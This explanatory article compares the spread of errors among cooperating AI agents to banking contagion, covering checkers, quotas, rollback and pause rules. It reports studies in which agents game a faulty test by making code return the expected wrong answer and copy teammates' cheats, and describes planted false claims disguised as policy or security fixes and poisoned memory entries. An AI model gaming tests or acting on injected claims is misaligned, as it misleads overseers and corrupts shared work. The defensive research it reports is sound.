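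In the shared-store version of the bus pipeline, each researcher that repeats a wrong number may make the next researcher more likely to repeat it. The growing number of agreeing notes then has an effect like a falling price in a fire sale.

But nothing forces a researcher to react this way. A bank below its minimum has to sell even if it thinks the market price is wrong, whereas a researcher can open the city's table and write down the correct number. The matrix of links also covers this effect already, so treating the folder as a fire sale would count it twice.

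A shared codebase can come closer to a fire sale. Suppose agents may submit code only when their own tests pass. One agent changes a function that two others use, and their tests fail. They change the function back, and the first agent's test fails again. The rule forces the agents to act, and each repair breaks the shared function for another agent. Unlike bond sales, repairs don't have to conflict. The process would stop if one agent found a version of the function that passes every test.

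### Retries can exhaust a shared quota

The closest thing to a fire sale in an ordinary pipeline may be a shared limit on requests. Suppose a search service accepts 100 requests per minute from a group of agents and rejects the rest. The agents normally send 96. A brief fault causes 10 requests to fail, and the agents try again in the next minute. The table shows how many requests fail if the agents send one or two new requests for each failure.

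| New requests per failure | At the start | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 10 | 16 | 28 | 52 |

If each failure leads to one new request, the agents clear the backlog using their four spare requests per minute. But if each failure leads to two, perhaps because an agent tries two different searches when one fails, the failures multiply even though the original fault is gone.

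This process meets all three conditions for a fire sale. The agents share a quota, their instructions to finish the task make them retry, and their retries leave less of the quota for everyone. Spare capacity works like a bank's buffer. If each failure leads to two new requests, a fault that first affects fewer than four requests dies out, and one that affects more than four grows.

The agents here spread delay, which can lead to a false output if an agent has to answer anyway. If R2 can't open the charger's price list and uses a price it remembers from training, it adds an error that no other agent passed to it. Letting R2 report that it couldn't find the price would work like suspending the insurers' test in 2001, because both remove a rule that forces action. Making agents wait longer after each failed attempt would also help.

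The example is invented, and none of the studies of correlated errors tested for this. An engineer could easily check for it by lowering the quota in a test run and counting failed requests.

### When agents hold deposits and lend money

The banking models apply most directly when agents themselves make financial decisions. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests this in a simulation called FRAIL. In one scenario, 15 agents have deposits in a bank and decide in each of 12 rounds how likely they are to withdraw. The bank pays from cash first, then sells assets at a discount. In another scenario, eight agents have lent money to a borrower and choose whether to demand repayment or renew their loans.

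Both the bank and the borrower could survive if the agents stayed, but the bank failed in 77% of runs and the borrower in 83%. With four of the seven models tested, the bank failed in all five runs. With DeepSeek's model, the bank always survived but the borrower never did, so a model that is safe in one financial setting may not be safe in another.

Early withdrawals hurt the bank because it must sell assets for less than they will later be worth. If it gets 0.70 for an asset that will be worth 1, paying out 7 uses up assets that would have been worth 10. The remaining depositors then have more reason to withdraw. Of the 29 failures in the lending scenario, 26 happened before the borrower's first assets had matured.

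This feedback can start without any agent making a factual error, but it is a bank run rather than a fire sale that spreads between banks. Each run of the experiment has only one bank or borrower, and the discount on its assets is fixed in advance, so selling more doesn't lower the price for other owners. The experiment therefore tests how agents respond to each other's withdrawals, not the effects of overlapping portfolios.

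Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was possible but avoidable, so the 77% failure rate isn't an estimate for real banks. All the agents in a run also used the same model, which could have led many of them to withdraw at once. Runs with mixed models would help to separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of watching deposits disappear.

Binding commitments made the bank safer. Its failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members temporarily gave up the right to withdraw. The rate was 46% when the bank could pay depositors to stay, as the promised payments added to its debts and fewer depositors committed early. In the lending scenario, agreements that the borrower organised and that involved no payment worked best, with a failure rate of 37%.

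### A falling price doesn't always make agents sell

Ross and colleagues tested agents in a market with a shared price. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents saw a noisy estimate of this value and chose whether to buy or sell. Their orders moved the price. As language models replaced traders that acted at random, the price followed the true value more closely.

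Here the feedback made the market more stable, because agents bought when the price fell below the true value, which pushed it back up. In a fire sale, a lower price leads to more selling. Agents in this market had limited cash but no debts or leverage targets, so a falling price didn't force them to sell.

The market did much worse when the agents received false information. In every round, they all read eight comments claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. All three models tested often traded in the wrong direction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right direction only 42% of the time.

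The comments came from outside the market in each round, so common exposure can explain this result without a spiral. Ross and colleagues consider their study closest to the research on common exposure. The comments told agents to use the lower value when trading, so the experiment partly measures how well they follow instructions. The result is still a reason for caution in a pipeline where every agent reads the same news feed, but it isn't evidence of a fire sale.

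A direct test would give the agents debts and a minimum ratio of equity to assets, lower the price once, and send no further false information. If agents close to the minimum sold and pushed others below it, the market would have a fire sale. Running the same test without the minimum would show how much of the selling the rule caused.

### Listing what the agents in the bus pipeline share

Models of overlapping portfolios use a network that links banks to assets instead of to each other. An engineer can draw a similar network for agents by listing everything that several of them depend on. For the bus pipeline, the list might look like this:

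| Shared dependency | Agents that rely on it | Can their reactions make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | All eight, if they run on the same one | No |
| The city's table | Every researcher that counts buses | No, if agents can only read it |
| The planner's version of the question | All four researchers | No, in the one-way version |
| The limit on searches | All four researchers | Yes, if they retry too quickly |

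The list doesn't show how serious each dependency is. To measure that, the engineer can give several researchers the same counting tasks with known answers, without letting them read each other's notes. If they tend to be wrong on the same tasks, the cause must be something they share. Repeating the test with a different model for one researcher, and then with a different table, would show which dependency matters more.

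Letting the researchers read each other's notes again would show how much adoption adds. Adoption and shared dependencies should be tested together because their combined effect can be much larger than that of either alone. In Caccioli and co-authors' simulations of Austria's banks, losses through loans and losses through shared assets could together destabilise the system if the banks' other investments were similar enough, even when neither caused a large cascade separately. In the bus pipeline, an editor that rejects a number from one researcher might accept it from two. A shared misreading can put the same wrong number in two researchers' notes before any researcher has adopted it from another.

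## Sizing the checks that take the place of bank capital

Capital absorbs a bank's losses dollar for dollar, whether they come from bad loans or falling bond prices. A bank's capital therefore equals the loss it can take before it harms its lenders. The clearing rule and the threshold rule both depend on this.

Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, describe in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* how international rules determine how much capital a bank must hold. The bank first estimates its expected loss by multiplying the probability that borrowers default by the share of the money it would not recover and the amount they owe. If borrowers owe 1,000, 2% of them default in a year and the bank loses 40% of what those borrowers owe, the expected loss is 8. The bank covers this with the interest it charges and money it sets aside. Capital covers losses beyond that,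 up to a level that losses should exceed in only one year in a thousand, according to the formula.

### Three reasons why agents may have no capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing protects against agents' errors the way capital protects a bank against losses. Capital works only when losses can be measured in a common unit, but in one session an agent might leak a password, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. A firm could put a price on each of these, but doing so would only hide a judgement about how much each harm matters.

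Protections for agents also can't be added into a single total the way a bank's capital can, so extra review can't replace a missing backup. Review stops an unpredictable share of harmful actions, backups reduce the damage from the rest, and an off switch helps only if someone uses it in time.

Finally, no reserve can undo irreversible harm, so Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a firm has to make such harm impossible in advance. These are the most relevant rows of their comparison, in simplified form:

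| In banking | Nearest thing among agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent challenge of a bank's models | Testers who try to make the agents fail | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Share of a bad loan that the bank doesn't recover | Damage that remains after detection and repair | Partly |
| Capital against unexpected losses | Review, backups and limits on what agents can do | No |
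| One unit of capital offsets one unit of loss | None | No |
| Separate roles for business, risk control and audit | The same roles, applied to agents | Yes |

### Testing the argument

The lack of a common unit matters most to a firm that has to compare different harms. It matters less for predicting how an error spreads, because the contagion models track one false claim and count the agents that adopt it.

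The point about adding up is correct, but an engineer can still size a protection with diminishing returns. In a simulation with invented values, Nagaraj and Lee found that a unit of review reduced severe losses by $4,056 when there was hardly any review and by $589 when there was already a lot. They also derive a formula for controls that reduce harm by a constant proportion per unit:

units needed = ln(H / B) / λ

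Here H is the harm without the control, B is the harm the firm accepts, and λ measures how strongly each unit of the control reduces harm. For a checker that misses 30% of errors, λ is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2. If checkers miss errors independently, reducing an error rate from 10% to 1% takes 1.9 of them, which rounds up to two. The first lowers the rate by 7 percentage points and the second by only 2.1, whereas a second unit of capital absorbs as much loss as the first.

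The argument about irreversible harm assumes that review can't stop a catastrophic action before it happens. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, such an action costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.6% of sessions. The worst 1% of sessions must then lose almost $30,000 on average, far more than the $2,500 that the firm accepts. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under that assumption, no amount of review or backup can bring the loss within the firm's limit. They acknowledge that the result weakens if review can stop the action in time. In their simulation, catastrophic actions alone brought the average loss in the worst sessions to about $148,000. Review that blocked these actions regardless of their size would therefore have to stop at least 98% of them to meet the limit. This is a demanding target, but a firm can test whether its review meets it.

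The number of sessions matters too. In another of their simulations, review blocked some irreversible actions, but about 0.066% of sessions still ended in a catastrophe. At that rate, a firm with a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes. For actions that agents take this often, removing the ability is safer than relying on review, for example by not letting a customer-service agent make payments.

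### Where a buffer still works

Spare time works much like capital. If the city waits 24 hours before it orders the chargers, and it takes 15 hours to notice an error and 5 to cancel the order, the wait absorbs the delay with 4 hours left. Each extra hour of waiting would absorb one more hour of delay, but the wait only helps if someone checks the number. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar condition for agents that drift gradually towards harm. The time to detect the problem and react has to be shorter than the time the agents take to leave the safe range.

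For reversible actions, Nagaraj and Lee make a similar calculation. They subtract the harm that protections can undo from the harm that agents can do, with weights that depend on conditions. If an agent can corrupt 1,000 records and the firm can restore 800 in time, 200 are uncovered. If an attack halves the number the firm can restore, 600 are uncovered. This is like subtracting a bank's capital from its loss, but it works only within one type of harm, and the protection may be weakest when the firm needs it most.

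If a wrong figure leads the city to buy too many chargers, a reserve or an insurance policy can pay for the extra ones, but neither can stop another agent from adopting the figure. A bank's capital both pays for a loss and stops it from spreading, because banks pass on the loss itself. Agents pass on a false belief, and the loss may come much later, so the firm needs checks to stop the belief from spreading as well as money to cover the damage.

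### How much a check has to catch

In the shared-store version of the bus pipeline, errors have a growth factor of 1.8 when β is 0.3 and the correction rate is 0.5. Suppose a checker reads every note before it enters the folder and stops a share c of the false ones. Only 1 − c of them can still mislead other researchers, so the growth factor becomes 1.8(1 − c). It falls below 1 if c is greater than 0.44. In general, the check has to catch more than

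c = 1 − 1 / growth factor

The table applies this to the other values of β and the correction rate considered earlier for the shared store.

| Pass-on probability | Correction rate | Growth factor without the check | Share the check must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.67 | None |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 0.57 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 0.11 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 85% |

A fairly poor checker would be enough in the second row, but the calculation assumes that a checker may catch an error it missed before. If the checker misreads the city's table just as R1 did, it will miss that error every time. The growth factor for that error then stays at 1.8, even if the checker catches 90% of errors overall. An engineer should therefore measure the checker's average catch rate and also test whether it catches the same false claim on repeated attempts.

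The one-way pipeline needs a different target, because its growth factor is already zero. With β at 0.9, R1's error has a 73% chance of reaching the report. If the city accepts a 5% chance of that, a check on the route must catch at least 93% of errors (1 − 0.05/0.73).

### Two checkers can miss the same errors

Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors will both miss 9% if their misses are independent. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

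p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is each checker's miss rate and r is the correlation. With r at 0.6, this comes to 21.6%. The difference matters little when the growth factor starts at 1.8, but it is decisive at 6.7.

| Checks | Errors missed | Growth factor, starting from 1.8 | Growth factor, starting from 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Two, independent | 9% | 0.16 | 0.6 |
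| Two, correlation of 0.6 | 21.6% | 0.39 | 1.4 |

Adding more checkers may not solve the problem. Suppose the checkers are correlated because they all give the same verdict in 60% of cases and judge independently in the rest. However many there were, they would together miss at least 18% of errors (0.6 × 30%), so the growth factor of 6.7 would never fall below 1.2.

Language models that judge the same material share many errors. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

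A checker can also depend on the same faulty tool as the agent it checks, a problem that *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) includes in its model. If R1 and the reviewer both open the city's table with a program that drops a column, the reviewer will confirm the wrong number. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, studies when checking close votes is better than checking cases picked at random. Kurni warns that a large majority can reflect a single mistake if the agents share wrong evidence. A rule that checks only close votes would miss such a mistake.

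Checks also take resources away from the work. A bank's capital funds loans until it is needed to absorb a loss, but a check uses up tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a handover in which one token budget has to cover a summary, the next agent's work, a check and one retry. Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends on the tokens it takes from the other steps as well as the share of errors it catches.

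Suppose an agent makes an error 10% of the time with the full budget, but 20% of the time if part of the budget goes to a check. When the check catches an error, the agent retries, and the retry also fails 20% of the time. If the check catches 70% of errors, the final error rate is 8.8%, slightly better than the 10% without a check. If it catches only 60%, the rate is 10.4%, so the pipeline would do better without it.

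### Withstanding several failures at once

An engineer might want a guarantee that no group of k failures can start a cascade, rather than a reduction in the average spread. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) gives an exact condition for this. It models human institutions, such as police departments and banks, in which misconduct by some members puts pressure on others to join in. Each member i has a threshold θ<sub>i</sub>, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the pressure on i when member j misbehaves. Members who start to misbehave never stop.

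For each member, one ranks the incoming pressures from largest to smallest and adds up the first k. The institution withstands any k or fewer simultaneous failures if and only if, for every member,

sum of the k largest pressures on i < θ<sub>i</sub>

For example, a member with a threshold of 1.5 that faces pressures of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 can withstand any two failures, because they add up to at most 1.4. Three failures could add up to 1.6 and exceed the threshold. The proof is that if the worst group of k failures pushes no other member over its threshold in the first step, nothing has changed by the second step, so no one fails later either.

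In banking terms, if lenders recover nothing from failed banks, each bank's capital must exceed the sum of its k largest loans to other banks. The earlier example of a core bank doesn't meet this condition even for a single failure (k = 1), because each of the core bank's lenders has capital of 1 and has lent it 2.

Suppose three research agents count the buses and the editor agent accepts only a number that at least two of them report. Each wrong count has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2, so the editor can withstand one wrong count.

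The condition requires fixed thresholds. If an agent has a 30% chance of adopting any false note, a single error can get through, so no guarantee is possible. The condition is therefore most useful for rules that ordinary software enforces, such as rejecting any number without two matching sources.

Harris and Topaz also consider members whose misconduct makes others less likely to join in, perhaps because it triggers an investigation. Such members may help on average, but they don't improve the guarantee, because the worst possible group of k leaves them out. Similarly, an agent whose obvious errors put the others on guard doesn't protect against a subtle error from a different agent.

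The condition can also conflict with coordination. Suppose coordination requires every member to have two colleagues whose combined influence over that member is at least 0.8. One of the two must then have an influence of at least 0.4, so a single failure can start a cascade if anyone has a threshold of 0.4 or less. With an orchestrator, one agent supplies all the influence. But this result assumes that the same influence both coordinates people and spreads harm. Agents can partly separate these effects, for example if workers accept the planner's division of tasks but check its factual claims.

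### A filter that checks every message

Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between agents and breaks each message into separate claims. It lets through claims that follow from ones it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the filter sends the message back to its author with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. It handles new claims in one of three modes. The fast mode passes them on labeled as uncertain, the balanced mode verifies only those from hubs, and the strict mode verifies them all.

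They tested the filter in three systems by planting false claims, either plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table compares the filter with asking agents to review their own messages, a guardrail that replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, and a guard that restricts which agent may act next. The figures for disguised claims are averages calculated from the results for each system.

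| Protection | Runs without final infection, all claims | Disguised claims only | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, fast | 89% | 86% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 90% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-review | 32% | 6% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message guardrail | 79% | 69% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
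| Guard on who acts next | 76% | 68% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Plain false claims rarely succeeded even without protection, so disguised ones are a better test of the protections. The filter still worked well against disguised claims, while self-review was almost useless. The guardrail and the guard stopped many infections, but mostly by preventing the agents from producing anything usable. Only the filter reliably kept the pipeline working, as capital keeps a bank open when it absorbs a loss.

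Runs with the filter's fast mode used roughly three times as many tokens as unprotected runs, which used about 7,400 in a related test. But the token counts in the table leave out failed runs. If failed runs used as many tokens as successful ones, each usable result would take about 24,000 tokens with the fast mode and 180,000 with the guardrail.

These experiments also give a rough value for c. In LangGraph, the pass-on probability that best fitted the data fell from 0.42 without the filter to 0.07 in the fast mode and 0.04 in the strict mode. A filter that caught 83% and 90% of errors, respectively, would produce the same drops. In AutoGen, the probability fell from 0.26 to 0.05 in both modes, a reduction of 81%.

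However, the filter should have failed the growth-factor test, because the fitted correction rate fell to zero in both systems. Without correction, an error in a loop grows if the pass-on probability is above zero. The filter worked because the growth was slow and the runs were short. The values for LangGraph imply that a small error multiplies by about 1.65 per round without the filter and 1.12 with it in fast mode. After five rounds, the error is 12 times as large without the filter but only 1.8 times with it. A pipeline that stops after a few rounds may therefore need a weaker check than the growth factor suggests, and one that runs for weeks may need a stronger one.

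The filter's verification step used a knowledge base the researchers built for the experiments. A pipeline that investigates new questions may have no such reference, so its results could be worse.

### Why built-in reviewers didn't stop the error

In Xie and colleagues' experiment with the outdated notice about a data source, all six systems had an agent assigned to review the work. In five of them, every agent adopted the notice, so the reviewers must have too.

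According to Nagaraj and Lee, bank supervisors expect the people who challenge a bank's models to be able to spot mistakes, have a reason to look for them, and have enough influence to get them fixed. The reviewers in these systems seem to have lacked at least the ability to spot the mistake. In LangChain, the reviewer saw only what earlier agents had produced. In CrewAI, it followed the manager's instructions and didn't read the other workers' messages directly. An agent in either position can find contradictions in the work it sees, but it has little chance of detecting that a plausible notice is out of date.

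A check's power to stop errors matters just as much. When Xie and colleagues let the filter detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2% without protection. This version also used about 35,000 tokens per run, nearly five times as many as runs without protection. A reviewer that can only add comments may similarly use many tokens and change very little.

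### Should hubs get the most checks?

Banking rules require the most important banks to hold extra capital, and the filter's balanced mode seems to copy this successfully. It prevented almost as many infections as the strict mode while using about half the tokens. But no single system showed both the full benefit and the saving in tokens. For claims disguised as company policy, the table gives the share of runs that avoided infection, then the tokens per safe run.

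| System | Fast | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, with a central agent | 58%, 14,400 | 86%, 38,300 | 85%, 37,900 |
| AutoGen, where all agents share a conversation | 97%, 30,000 | 95%, 30,100 | 100%, 77,800 |
| MetaGPT, a chain | 85%, 16,000 | 88%, 23,200 | 95%, 49,600 |

In LangGraph, verifying the hub's claims helped a lot but used as many tokens as verifying everything. In AutoGen, the balanced mode saved more than half the tokens but did no better than the fast mode, probably because a shared conversation has no real hub. In MetaGPT, the balanced mode achieved about a third of the strict mode's improvement over the fast mode. Concentrating checks on hubs therefore makes sense when there is a clear hub, but the average savings across these systems are a poor predictor of how many tokens it will use.

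The comparison with extra capital also depends on where the check sits. A core bank's capital absorbs its losses whatever their source, whereas a check on messages to an orchestrator doesn't catch the orchestrator's own errors. The balanced mode avoids this problem because it verifies what hubs send out. But if one checker examines everything the hub sends, any error it can't recognise may reach every worker. It would be safer for workers to check the most important claims again, using a different tool or source.

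The bus pipeline has no orchestrator, but every route from the researchers to the report passes through the reviewer. In the shared-store version, an error that starts with R1 has a 3.4% chance of eventually reaching the writer. A reviewer that caught 70% of the errors it now lets through would reduce this to about 1%, whichever researchers held the error. The growth factor among the researchers would stay at 1.8, because they would still read each other's unchecked notes. Lowering it requires checking the notes before they enter the shared folder.

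## Correcting an error after other agents have adopted it

Even a good reviewer misses some errors, and other agents may have built on them by the time anyone notices. Governments and central banks face a similar problem when a bank failure has already started to spread. Most of their rescue tools supply money or time, which usually isn't what agents need, because extra resources don't remove a false claim from an agent's notes.

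### Rescuing Bank A

If the depositors of Bank A, from the first example, suddenly want more cash than it has, the central bank can lend it the money and take its bonds as security. A then doesn't have to sell the bonds in a fire sale. The loan can't make an insolvent bank solvent, because it adds as much to the bank's debts as to its cash.

After Bank B fails to repay its loan of 10, A's debts exceed its assets by 4. A government or private investor could recapitalise A (supply it with new capital). An injection of 10 would restore A's capital to 6, and Bank D would get back the full 14 it lent.

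If nobody wants to recapitalise A, the authorities can close it in an orderly way. They might move its deposits and good loans to another bank and leave D with the loss of 4. Customers then keep access to their money, and nobody has to sell A's bonds in a rush.

| Tool for banks | Nearest tool for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency loan | More time or tokens | Helps an agent finish its checks, but doesn't correct what it already believes |
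| New capital | None | Capital covers any loss, while a correction works only against a particular claim |
| Orderly closure | Replacing an agent with a fresh copy | A copy is cheap, but it can inherit the error through the old agent's notes |
| Moving bad loans to a separate company | Quarantining doubtful notes | A note can mix true and false claims |
| Trading halt | Pausing the agents | The error is still in their contexts when they resume |
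| None | Retraction or warning | Telling Bank A that B's debt is bad doesn't repay it |
| None | Rollback to an earlier state | A bank can't take back payments that now belong to others |

### An error can outlast its source

The simplest response to a faulty agent is to switch it off. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of six agents. One agent promoted a false claim about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented product. The other five could read messages, search a simulated web and keep private notes. If they accepted the claim, they published articles supporting it.

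The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Without contact with the group, the models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds in the group, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and layout. In tests with two small models, the researchers removed the agent promoting the claim after round 5. The articles and private notes remained, and by round 10 acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility.

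Banerjee and Moghaddas found the same persistence in groups of 30 agents. They first measured how readily an agent gives up a claim. They told each agent that it believed the claim and how many of its ten peers still did, then asked it to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They then ran a simulation in which they made some agents permanent believers, raised their share step by step from zero to 40%, and lowered it to zero again. The same share of permanent believers could produce different levels of belief across the group, depending on whether that share was rising or falling.

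The claim spread through the group only after considerable pressure. When the pressure then fell, every agent kept believing the claim, even when no permanent believers were left. The curves for rising and falling pressure therefore form a loop. This pattern is called hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. For the main model, the area of the loop was 0.067 for a forecast of 22°C in Boston, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for 45°C.

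The implausible forecast has the larger area because it was harder to get agents to adopt it. The area doesn't show that they held it more firmly, since all three forecasts stayed at full adoption on the way down. Plausibility seems to affect how easily agents adopt a claim more than how long they keep it, which fits Yu and colleagues' results.

Xie and colleagues' model has a constant correction rate, so any error eventually dies out if the growth factor falls below 1. But if agents hardly ever abandon a claim that all their peers accept, the correction rate falls close to zero once the claim has spread. A check strong enough to stop an error from spreading may therefore be too weak to remove it after it has spread.

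However, nobody in Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulation told the agents that the forecast was wrong. After the pressure ended, each agent was still told that its peers agreed with it, so it had no reason to change its position. The experiment shows that a false consensus may not fade by itself, but it doesn't show that one would survive a correction.

### Reaching every agent with the correction

Yu and colleagues found that adding articles refuting the claim to the simulated web from round 6 reduced final acceptance from 84% to 57%. Sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28%. The share of claims that all five agents accepted fell even more with the direct correction, from 82% to 11%.

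The refutations may have had less effect because agents had to find them. Each search returned only three results, and by the end of round 5 the web could contain 31 articles supporting the claim, one from before the first round and up to six from each round since. In the bus pipeline, putting a corrected count in the shared folder might therefore be much less effective than sending it to each agent that used the old one.

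Relying on agents to pass on a correction is also risky. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, a 2026 study of groups with one deceptive agent, 83% of members that had taken up only the true testimony in the first round also took up the false testimony by the second, while only 38% of those that started with the false testimony took up the true one. A correction may therefore spread more slowly than the error.

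Even the direct message left about a third of the original acceptance in place. In a large team where an error multiplies by 1.4 per round, as in the shared-store example, removing it from two-thirds of the agents that hold it would not help for long. The error would return to its old level in about three rounds, unless agents that had read the correction were harder to convince again. A correction therefore has to come with a change that stops further spread, such as removing the false note.

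### What gets harder with time

To measure the effect of timing, Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of false context that agents produced before someone intervened. The average was 1.0 rounds for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. They call this growing burden "consensus inertia".

The numbers measure how much needed correcting, but not whether corrections became less effective. The count would rise with time even if every correction worked immediately. A better test would give the same correction at different steps and count how many agents still relied on the error a few rounds later.

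Some evidence suggests that late correction can also fail because a check meant to keep out errors rejects the correction. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied agents that wrote records for themselves and later read them back. Without any attacker, the share of false records could reach 99%. The researchers tried a check that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority of existing ones. Such a check can protect a store at the start, but once most of the records were false, it accepted the false claim and rejected the correction.

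While an error is still spreading, its growth rate determines how many more agents will need correcting after a delay. If the number of wrong agents grows by a factor of 1.4 each round, one wrong agent in a large team becomes about 5 after five rounds and 29 after ten.

### Undoing everything that depended on the error

An engineer can save an agent's state and restore it later, which isn't possible with a bank. But restoring one agent may not be enough. According to *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), a rollback has to remove the false premise and every belief derived from it, directly or indirectly, while keeping beliefs that don't depend on it. In the bus pipeline, the rollback would have to remove the count of 2,100 and the total of $105 million but keep the price of a charger.

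Deleting false notes is sometimes enough. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that built towers of blocks had noted that it couldn't place blocks reliably and should throw them instead. When researchers deleted this note from a copy of the agent, the copy could find out what worked by trying again, and it built taller towers.

Deleting an error isn't enough if the agent can't rediscover the truth. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a button in an office program. It had stored a wrong label as raw evidence, as an observation based on that evidence and as a short answer. Deleting these memories didn't restore the right answer. A full reset also failed, because it erased useful context. Replaying the steps of the task with the corrected evidence worked. This is a single case, but the bus error is similar. Deleting $105 million from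 the editor's summary leaves a gap, and someone has to repeat the calculation to get $60 million.

Quarantine works best when the false material is easy to separate. The *memorywire* paper (2026), which describes a standard format for agents' memory operations, compares seven ways to clean a memory store planted with 30 malicious entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best. But when false instructions were embedded in otherwise correct notes from trusted sources, no automatic method could remove them without also deleting the correct information, so those notes were left for a human to review. An honest researcher's mistake is likely to pose the same problem, since R1's note may also contain correct facts about the city's depots.

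Rollback is hardest once an agent has acted in the world. If a purchasing agent has already ordered the chargers, restoring its earlier state doesn't cancel the order. The restored agent may even order them again. Wang and colleagues explain that it can send a slightly different request, which the supplier's server treats as new. The restored agent can also conflict with other agents that still have messages it has no record of sending.

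*Planarian* (2026), a system for running agents, records an action that would undo each change an agent makes to an outside service. During a rollback, it carries out these actions. For example, it can cancel an order, but only if the supplier accepts cancellations. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other persistent state.

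### Stopping agents from copying a cheat

The largest study of how to stop spread among agents concerns cheating rather than factual errors. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, although about 80% of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. The agents faced a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, for example by making a program return the wrong answer that the test expected. Vaid instructed them not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete.

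When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence telling teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents (6%) cheated.

Examples had an even larger effect. In the teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking a cheat as rejected in the record reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record, a form of quarantine, would stop the copying.

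The table compares other ways to limit the damage. Each row comes from a separate experiment, except the two rows on warnings in small teams, which come from the same experiment.

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a line that says an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning in the team chat, with one unlabelled cheat in view | 76% | 15% |
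| Two warnings in the same situation | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked much better if the system hadn't yet approved the cheat. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. In the large networks, keeping cheating at 12% after three rounds required warnings from 64 honest agents that Vaid had planted, a quarter of the 256 agents.

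Replacing the agent also reduced repeated cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. But these notes concerned a different problem. If R1's replacement receives a note that the city has 2,100 electric buses, it may inherit the error in full.

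Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Choosing a model that resists copying may therefore work better than any warning, but which model resists may depend on the task. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These results may not fully apply to false claims. Cheating helped an agent pass the test, while a researcher gains nothing from the wrong number of buses, so a factual error may be easier to correct. But the agents knew that cheating broke the rules, while an agent that adopts a false number usually has no sign that it is wrong. Most of the warnings also reached agents before they had cheated, so the results are better evidence of how to protect the next agent than of how to correct one that has already gone wrong.

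### Pausing agents as exchanges pause trading

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall in prices. Under the rules described by the SEC, the US markets regulator, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 share index at most times of the trading day stops trading for 15 minutes. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose similar rules for agents. A sudden increase in transactions between agents, or one group's use of an unusual share of resources, might trigger a halt. The response could range from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Work would resume after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Overseers would also need a record of every task agents delegated. In the bus pipeline, pausing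 the planner wouldn't stop the researchers it had already briefed.

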